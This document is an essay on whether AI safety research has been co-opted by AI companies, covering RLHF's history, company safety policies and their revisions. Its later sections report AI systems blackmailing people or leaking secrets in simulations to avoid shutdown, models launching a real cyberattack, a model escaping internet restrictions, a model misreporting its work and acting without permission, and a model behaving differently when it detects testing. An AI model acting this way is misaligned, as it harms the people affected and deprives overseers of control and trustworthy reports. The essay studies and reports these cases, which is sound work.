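Frontier AI companies employ only a minority of safety researchers, but those researchers' work has changed the whole industry. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers developed as a first step toward controlling very capable AI. It became a standard part of building commercial chatbots, and people in the field still disagree about whether it has improved safety more than it has increased sales.

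### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This teaches it a great deal but doesn't make it follow instructions. It may answer a question with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of questions. RLHF trains the model further to give answers that people prefer.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked the model's different answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to raise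 its scores. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, respectively.

The reward model turns people's choices into numbers. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices.

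Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) appeals to alignment researchers because it is very hard to define a good answer, and RLHF only requires people to recognise one. But the model learns to produce whatever the raters like, so if they can't tell a correct answer from a convincing false one, RLHF will reward both.

### From a safety proposal to a chatbot

Paul Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015, two years before joining OpenAI full-time. Christiano (2023) explains in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they judged to be good. He expected simple versions of this to fail eventually, because an advanced system might do things too complicated for people to judge, or behave well only until it was powerful enough to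 stop.

Christiano and others proposed ways to deal with this, known together as scalable oversight. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who may be able to spot a bad argument even if they couldn't solve the problem alone. All these ideas required AI to learn from slow, expensive human judgments, which most machine-learning researchers thought impractical before 2017. RLHF was meant to show that AI could learn this way.

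The first experiments with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in 2017, trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year and favoured debate as a safety method, led a team that applied RLHF to language models and finished its first project in 2019. A follow-up project on summarising text worked so well that some of the team began preparing the method for OpenAI's products.

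The result was InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues describe. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of bias.

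InstructGPT was a real alignment result, since the model did more of what its users intended. It was also very good for business, because OpenAI could now sell a model that customers liked better, was a hundredth of the size, and cost much less to run. The training prompts came largely from people trying out OpenAI's service. Almost half asked the model to write something, and many others asked for ideas or answers to questions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model mostly with the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not with human values in general.

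*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) describes how RLHF spread to the other companies. Irving moved to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had doubted that the approach would work but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a testbed for alignment research, and the company's researchers soon used RLHF to train a similar assistant, the predecessor of Claude.

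At OpenAI, John Schulman worked on WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. His safety argument was roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, although a colleague on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling them the argument was weak. A member of Schulman's team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

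By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, alignment researchers had helped build chatbots at all three companies. Anthropic held back its chatbot until after ChatGPT appeared, and Ngo credits the company for this.

### Ngo's argument that alignment research backfired

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argues that safety researchers did a lot to speed up AI over the past decade while believing, or at least saying, that they were making it safer. He calls this "pessimization", the tendency of people to produce the opposite of what they set out to do, and includes himself in much of the criticism.

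The field's plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Ngo thinks this plan ruled out almost nothing, because judging whether work fit it depended on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Christiano's early theoretical work addressed the hard problem of overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, and RLHF was meant to prepare for that work. Dario Amodei then argued for larger language models, partly because RLHF research needed better models to train. Each step had a safety argument, but to outsiders the last one looked the same as a company's race to build bigger models. Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2.

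People could also say that if they did not build something, someone less careful would. Ngo replies that the most likely "someone else" was often another safety researcher at DeepMind or Anthropic who was using the same excuse.

According to Ngo, fear of criticising powerful people and the attraction of money and prestige kept most people from objecting. He recalls downvoting a post that questioned the field's silence about AI companies, probably because he feared it would alienate OpenAI. He also believed Sam Altman's claim that faster progress would make AI safer by using up spare computing power, until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

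Ngo knew many of the people involved, so his testimony is useful, but it can't establish their motives. He is also not certain that speeding up AI did harm overall. He is more confident that nobody should trust people with power when their actions so often defeat their stated aims.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied in the essay's comments. He said he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place, and thought it basically inevitable that progress on alignment would help companies sell AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. But he objected that Ngo had counted the harms of this research and left out its benefits. He noted that today's models could cause a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and that they reason in text people can read. Ngo replied that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened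 without the research. That is a fair point, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to show that the research backfired.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought researchers learn more about a method's failures by building it than by arguing about them. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

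Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT's success had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off because anyone could use it and the public had not noticed how far language models had come. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he added that Schulman's team would obviously have built RLHF or something equally good without him.

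InstructGPT gives some evidence about who is right. Ngo cites raters' preference for the small model over the large one as evidence that imitation would not have been enough. But the large model was the original GPT-3, which had not learned from the contractors' answers, so that result doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitation. A better test in the same paper compared InstructGPT with a version that had only learned to imitate good answers, and raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. RLHF therefore seems to have added a good deal, though more examples to imitate might have narrowed the gap.

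Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, pointed out that InstructGPT might have learned the tastes of its particular raters. Ouyang and colleagues partly checked this by using new raters, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ngo has since accepted that the problem might greatly reduce the hundredfold advantage in size.

Christiano also argued that delaying RLHF could be dangerous. If safety researchers withheld one ingredient of advanced AI, companies would keep accumulating others, such as chips, and AI would improve suddenly once someone supplied the missing ingredient. Earlier and steadier progress would give researchers more time to work with systems that were nearly dangerous, and he expected most of the useful safety work to happen during that period.

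Ngo objects that people used this argument to justify speeding up one ingredient of AI progress after another, always assuming that something else would keep progress slow. The argument also looks weaker if AI can soon improve its own software without more chips, as Christiano and others now think possible. One commenter replied that this self-improvement would still be slower if fewer chips existed when it started. The disagreement is about whether a year of preparation is more useful before or after AI becomes dangerous, which the history of RLHF doesn't settle.

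What happened to the rest of Christiano's plan is better evidence about co-optation. RLHF was supposed to lead to methods for overseeing systems that people cannot judge without help. Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled research of this kind at OpenAI, and neither made much progress. Anthropic replaced some of the human raters with AI ones, which makes training cheaper but doesn't obviously help a person check the result. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which was working on this kind of oversight.

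The companies therefore put much more engineering into the part of the plan that improved their products than into the part Christiano thought would matter most. This fits co-optation, but the neglected part was also much harder, and Marks's team still works on it. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to return to theory, which someone who mainly wanted money and influence probably wouldn't have done.

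### From philosophy to experiments

RLHF was part of a wider shift from work on foundations and strategy to technical safety research. The researcher who compiled the July 2026 tally of AI safety grants also recorded 323 events in the field since 2005, including publications, grants and the founding of organisations. Work on foundations and strategy made up 67% of events from 2005 to 2013 but 6% from 2024 to mid-2026, while technical safety research rose to about 60%.

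These percentages make the change look more dramatic than it was. In the first period, 67% is six of just nine events. In the last, 6% is about five of 82, not counting grants and other payments. The number of philosophical and strategic events hardly fell, even though the last period is much shorter, while everything else grew. The compiler also searched recent years far more thoroughly and warns that the counts reflect what was recorded, not how much happened.

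Counts of papers on a large preprint server give a fuller picture of recent years.

| Papers | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF and related methods | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |
| Interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| AI safety as a whole | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |

The rows come from separate keyword searches and overlap, so they should not be added together. The RLHF search also covers newer techniques such as direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model (*InstructionCP*, 2024). Many of these papers are probably by engineers who want a better chatbot and have no particular interest in AI safety. The growth in these papers shows that RLHF became ordinary machine learning, but it doesn't show that safety researchers all switched to it.

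Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, grew almost tenfold over the same period. It has some commercial value but is much less directly useful to a chatbot company than RLHF.

The biggest loss for theoretical work was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the small nonprofit where Yudkowsky had warned about the dangers of AI. In 2013 MIRI turned to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions. It later stopped publishing most of its results, partly to avoid helping anyone build more capable AI. In 2024 it moved from technical research to communications and policy because its leaders had come to think the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. They began calling for an international halt to the development of more advanced systems.

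MIRI's exit from technical research is hard to describe as co-optation, because MIRI gave up that work to oppose the companies more directly. But its departure left fewer people in technical research who thought the companies' whole approach was mistaken.

### What companies publish and what benchmarks measure

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The study used an OpenAI model to help sort the papers by subject. Companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while universities came to do almost all the research on ethics and bias.

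Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical advice and made-up answers. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives are one reason, since a company gains little by documenting the harm its product does. But the universities' share was only 6%, even though they don't sell chatbots. Universities may have avoided these subjects because the companies keep records of how people use their products to themselves, a practice Strauss and colleagues also criticize.

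In the study, safety and reliability made up about 18% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 13% of the universities'. This favours the companies in one respect, since people who worried about catastrophe wanted them to study alignment. Someone who worries about discrimination would see the same figures as evidence of neglect. The category also includes RLHF and other ways of improving a product, so it does not show how much of this work would help with a system that was trying to escape control.

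Published papers also give an incomplete picture of safety research. Marks says he publishes less than before, partly because some of his research makes models more valuable, and releasing it would mean arguing with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race or worry about helping competitors. Other companies can't adopt a safety technique that stays secret, so it can protect only the customers of the company that developed it.

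The companies' public statements also define safety in a way that suits them. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined 75 safety documents from three AI companies. The documents spread responsibility among companies, users and governments without making clear who is accountable. They present risk as urgent and wide-ranging, and the remedy as constant monitoring, testing and gradual release. On this view, releasing a product is part of making it safe. The study interprets the language of a small set of documents and doesn't trace how it changed, so it can't show that the companies took over an older meaning of safety.

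Richard Ren and colleagues studied a related problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They checked whether the models that scored well on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, were the same ones that scored well on everything. One of them wrote in a comment on Ngo's essay that about half of the safety benchmarks, including those that measured how well models satisfied human preferences, closely tracked general capability. A company could therefore report progress on these benchmarks just by building a more capable model.

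The tests still have value, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for many purposes. But the improvement would probably have happened without safety researchers. Ren and colleagues therefore recommended that developers of new safety benchmarks report how closely scores track capability. Another commenter asked for results on models from 2025 and 2026, which would matter a good deal because AI has changed so much since the study. The other half of the benchmarks are also evidence against a simple story in which the industry absorbed safety research, because greater capability alone improved scores on them much less reliably.

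### Interpretability and automated researchers

Interpretability has also moved closer to the companies' products. In May 2026 Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The company used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The method indicated that the model recognised it was being tested in 16 to 26% of benchmark transcripts but in under 1% of real use, which suggests that its good behaviour in tests may not carry over outside them.

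This could be goal displacement, in which a scientific aim gives way to work a company can use soon. But the result was awkward for Anthropic because it cast doubt on the company's own safety tests. Marks also argues that practical uses help researchers tell real insights from illusory ones, and notes that many interpretability researchers think their own field has produced shoddy work.

Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do some of the research themselves, is closer to the RLHF case. Its supporters hope that each generation of AI can help make the next one safe. For this to work, according to Marks, each system must be unable or unwilling to seize control, capable enough to help, and honest enough not to sabotage the work.

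Ngo thinks automating alignment research will repeat the mistake of RLHF, because a system that is good at alignment research will also be good at making AI more capable. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes a list in which he includes automated alignment researchers among the strategies likely to go wrong in the same way.

Much of the work these systems would have to do is also hard to score. Marks gives the example of investigating an incident and writing a report that conveys broadly what happened. Automation may therefore push research further toward problems people can already measure. Companies have good reason to measure faults that annoy their customers, but nobody yet has a good measure of whether a system much more capable than people would remain under human control.

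### Why the agenda changed

Better language models are the most convincing explanation for the move from philosophy to experiments. In 2013 there was no general-purpose AI system to test. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, a researcher could give a model instructions, watch it fail and try to correct it. Anthropic's first paper argued that researchers therefore no longer had a good excuse for avoiding the problem itself.

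Groups outside the companies changed too. Redwood Research and METR, for example, run experiments on language models. The July tally lists 24 new safety organisations in 2024, many with five people or fewer, working on interpretability, AI security and the reasoning that models write out. If company incentives alone had caused the move to experiments, these groups would be expected to have stayed closer to the old agenda.

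They are an imperfect comparison, though, because many depend on donors with a stake in Anthropic and recruit from the same small community. Some also have their own commercial plans, such as Goodfire, an interpretability company that has raised $50 million from investors.

Donors explain less of the change. In the July tally, agent foundations and scalable oversight received more grant money than expected from their number of papers, and interpretability received far less. Donors who wanted commercially useful research would have done the opposite. The comparison is crude, because theorists publish little and companies fund much interpretability research, but it gives no sign that donors deprived theory of money.

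Funders may have failed to reward restraint. In early 2023, members of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague discussed giving language models a scratchpad to think in and better software for acting as agents. They decided these ideas would mainly make AI more capable, so they didn't publish them and went back to theory. One member says the group then had trouble keeping people and raising money, although its funding has grown since 2026. He suspects the group would have become larger and better known if it had pursued the ideas. No one can verify this, but donors can't easily see results that a group chose to withhold.

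Company incentives best explain which experiments grew. They didn't create RLHF, since Christiano proposed it before OpenAI employed him. But once it worked, a company had good reason to give it staff and computing power, while debate and similar methods offered no comparable product. Foundations similarly strengthened some existing work in civil rights groups without having to change anyone's mind.

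### The result of the research test

AI safety looks more co-opted on this test than on money or employment. RLHF, its most widely used method, made the companies' products much better, and the harder research that was supposed to follow received less attention. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined could improve without any work aimed specifically at safety. These facts are evidence of co-optation even if Christiano is right that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF.

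But the field kept studying questions that are useless or inconvenient to the companies. Redwood studies AI that might turn against its developers. In 2025, Anthropic itself published an experiment in which some of 16 leading models blackmailed people or leaked secrets in simulations to avoid being shut down. Nearly a third of the events recorded since 2024 concern governance, though many of those are laws and summits rather than research.

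The debate over whether companies should build advanced AI systems at all has mostly moved from technical research to campaigning, as MIRI's history shows. Evans described a similar narrowing in bioethics, where debate shifted from a technology's purpose to its safe use. The people who asked the broader question in AI safety still ask it, but the researchers with access to the most capable models now mostly work on how to build them more safely.

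The order of events again fits shared origins better than a later takeover by the industry. Amodei, Christiano, Irving and Schulman worked on alignment inside the companies, and several of them helped build the products. They also changed the industry, since companies now routinely train models on human judgments of how an AI system should behave. Christiano had wanted this as a first step, and it is the part of his plan that companies had the strongest commercial reason to adopt.

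## Company safety commitments and their revision

Frontier AI companies rarely announce changes in their research priorities, but they publish and date their safety commitments. Outsiders can therefore see what happened to a commitment as it became harder to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best example to study because it was the first safety framework of its kind and Anthropic keeps the earlier versions online. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

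### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled its policy loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe such as a biological attack, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

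Anthropic would test for the next level every three months and whenever a model's effective computing power (which counts better training methods as well as more chips) had grown fourfold. If the tests found warning signs, training could continue only if the next level's safeguards were ready. Otherwise, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic could resume training after writing a new test and updating the policy with the board's approval. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

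Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Otherwise, Anthropic wrote, the fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic's commitment to pause came close to what people in AI safety had been asking for, and the company advertised it. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

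### What changed by February 2026

Anthropic loosened several promises before the major revision. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic published a reason for each change. After all three, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

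Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, is a complete rewrite.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When would Anthropic stop? | When a model nears a danger level before the safeguards are ready | When Anthropic has a clear lead and can't show that the risk is contained, or when all its close rivals have strong safeguards and it hasn't matched them |
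| Who decides? | Staff follow a set procedure, and the board approves changes to it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |
| Do rivals matter? | Only in an extreme emergency | Yes, their risks can help justify going ahead |
| How does it prepare for future models? | It defines each level's safeguards in advance | It publishes goals that are "not hard commitments" |
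| What does the public see? | Test results, where possible | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The trust in the table can appoint most of Anthropic's board. Under both versions of the policy, the board must consult the trust before making changes.

Some of the changes made the policy stricter. The Risk Reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if it thinks they pose significant extra risks, and must explain why the company went ahead with them. Anthropic also kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which apply whatever its rivals do. But the company had expected to require itself, at higher safety levels, to stop state hackers from stealing a model, and this became a recommendation for the whole industry instead.

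### Anthropic's reasons

In the new policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

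Anthropic (2026) also cited its experience as a reason for the revision. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models soon passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. It couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that some of the hardest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND had judged its own top security standard "currently not possible".

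Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the poor prospects for regulation were already known, and that the revision was mainly about "learning from design flaws". He thinks the old policy worked well up to ASL-3, getting many departments to cooperate on stopping users from tricking Claude into helping with weapons, which he doubts they would have done otherwise. But he writes that the next level's requirements were so vague and demanding that staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope they had more time.

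Karnofsky also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He helped develop the idea of these policies with METR in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. METR's first post on them suggested an exception for companies whose rivals rushed ahead, but Anthropic's first policy had only the narrow emergency clause. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

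Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy angered many people. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats it as a question of whether Anthropic can be trusted to keep its word. Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a reader asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to agree with most of it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades itself on them.

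### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic soon reached one of the new policy's thresholds, which covers AI that speeds up AI research so much that two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, take only one. On 2 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it might imminently meet this threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it said that it had. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the second amendment, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns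 where the research is heading.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Under the February policy, it must pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and get better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards. It must also publish its findings in a Risk Report and have at least one independent expert review them, which METR has begun to do. It would have to delay its models only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, or that all of them had safeguards it couldn't match.

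The old policy would have been far more demanding. Williams and Freund explain that the new threshold matches Anthropic's earlier definition of the higher of its two thresholds for AI research. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers once that threshold was reached. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without a pause, "potentially for years", or something equally drastic. He also reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such thresholds within two years. The company dropped the promise less than nine months before it announced that it had met the threshold.

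A strict reader of the old policy could reply that it applied to models, and that no model had yet crossed a threshold. The timing also has a more favourable explanation. Under the old rules, Anthropic had a strong incentive never to admit that it had reached a threshold with burdensome requirements, and Williams and Freund cite this as one argument for the change. In November Anthropic made such an admission, in a document that investors would read, but the consequences for the company were much milder than they would have been a year earlier.

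According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), Anthropic also said in the first amendment that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists the July version, 3.4, as current.

### OpenAI's dissolved safety teams

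In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team. Led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and the company was continually buying more chips. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never got close to even that amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI disbanded it that month.

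In September 2024 OpenAI created the smaller Mission Alignment team to promote the company's mission among employees and the public. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026, and its leader became the company's chief futurist. This is weaker evidence, because the team had no promised budget and companies often reorganise small teams. OpenAI also kept other safety researchers throughout, and they were about to have more influence than either dissolved team had.

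### The models OpenAI paused and scrapped

In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI models carried out a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing model development. Heath (2026) reported the slowdown for TIME in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and Ruwitch (2026) for NPR in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development*.

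刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model improves by trying tasks and getting scored. OpenAI then resumed some of this work but kept its largest planned run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

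A second pause followed in September, after an internal model got around the restrictions on its internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked its fixes. The company abandoned the escaped model's training run and planned to start a new one.

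On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra at all. The company had planned to launch the model by October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help, but researchers testing it inside OpenAI found that it was not always honest about what it had done and that it went ahead without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

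This is the best evidence so far that safety staff can stop a product. It also came at a bad time for OpenAI. The company's revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but it lost $12.3 billion on operations, and investors were complaining that it had fallen behind Anthropic. A company that cared only about catching up would have been reluctant to give up its next model.

刘 reports that some readers of the August announcement were skeptical, because outsiders can't check OpenAI's evidence and a company could cite safety to explain a training run that had simply gone badly. The September decision is harder to dismiss this way, since OpenAI admitted to specific and embarrassing faults. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. The Senate was also investigating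 the Hugging Face attack. Goldstone's objection to Gamson applies here, because a public scandal may have influenced the decision more than years of argument from the safety movement.

### From voluntary promises to law

Safety frameworks influenced the law even as companies were weakening them. California's SB 1047, which the state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks, write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, including the removal of the state's power to sue over poor precautions before any harm had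 occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Anthropic told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he vetoed it.

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers must now publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a similar agreement with the federal government.

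SB 53 is much weaker than its predecessor. It doesn't ban the release of dangerous models or require outside audits, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. A company can revise its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic addresses the law in a separate compliance document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

The European code, published in July 2025, comes closer to Anthropic's 2023 promise. It sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to keep developing or selling a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Each company proposes its own definition of "acceptable", but European regulators can question that definition, which nobody outside Anthropic could do under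 the 2023 policy.

Anthropic lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code among the successes of its policy. That is reasonable, because these laws require much the same documents that companies had been publishing voluntarily. For the same reason, complying takes those companies little extra effort. Lobbying for SB 53 is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than lobbying for SB 1047 would have been, and Anthropic supported SB 1047 only cautiously and after weakening it.

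### Displacement, learning or competition

These revisions have three possible explanations, which predict different things. If Anthropic's goals were being displaced, we would expect it to weaken promises shortly before they became burdensome and to replace action with paperwork. The timing fits this well. Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 security rules in the month they first applied, and it dropped its commitment to pause within a year of needing it. Merton also warned that officials can faithfully carry out duties after losing sight of their purpose, and Roadmaps and Risk Reports are duties of this sort.

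If the company was learning from experience, we would expect it to keep what worked, change what failed, and tighten some rules while loosening others. It did keep the ASL-3 safeguards, and it now reports on internal models. It also learned something from the unclear biology tests, since few people in 2023 expected that tests would go so long without settling whether a model was dangerous. But a company that cannot tell whether its models are dangerous could just as reasonably become more careful as drop the pause.

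The remaining possibility is that Anthropic still had the same goals as in 2023 but gave in to competition. If so, we would expect its promises to depend on what rivals do, and we would expect it to push hard for laws that bind everyone. The new policy fits the first prediction almost exactly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise concludes from the company's stock-market filing that it won't slow AI on its own. Its record of pushing for such laws is mixed, and Williams and Freund think it should campaign harder for regulation if it believes its own argument. Karnofsky's account fits this explanation poorly, because he says he does not think of the race as a coordination problem at all.

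OpenAI's conduct weakens the argument that a company cannot stop alone. It paused twice and scrapped a model while a richer rival was pulling ahead, and it survived. The pauses were short, and nobody has shown that they made the industry safer. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that Altman and Dario Amodei had both called for slower development earlier that month. TechSpot reports that the call helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, so agreeing on a slower pace carries its own risk.

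Competition seems the best explanation of Anthropic's revision, mainly because Anthropic gave that reason in the policy. Learning explains many of the details. Goal displacement in Merton's sense is harder to establish, since the people who dropped the commitment to pause knew what it was for.

### The result of the goals test

On this test, the evidence for co-optation is strong but incomplete. Anthropic promised to pause even if its rivals didn't, and OpenAI promised its safety team a large and measurable share of its computing power. These promises would have required the companies to give up the most, and neither lasted. Anthropic published and defended its reasons, which counts in its favour, but it changed the promise before anyone could see whether the company would keep it.

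The less demanding commitments lasted, and some are now law. OpenAI also gave up a finished model on the advice of its own safety researchers, which is the kind of loss that a co-opted movement shouldn't be able to impose. But the decision came after a summer in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's original policy was supposed to stop training before a model became that dangerous.

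## Evaluators outside the companies

Anthropic's current safety policy relies more on outside reviewers than its first one did. The company now publishes its reasons for going ahead with a model, and those reasons need checking. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done much of that work and has also investigated OpenAI. Both companies decide what METR sees and can remove confidential material from what it publishes.

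### METR's origins and income

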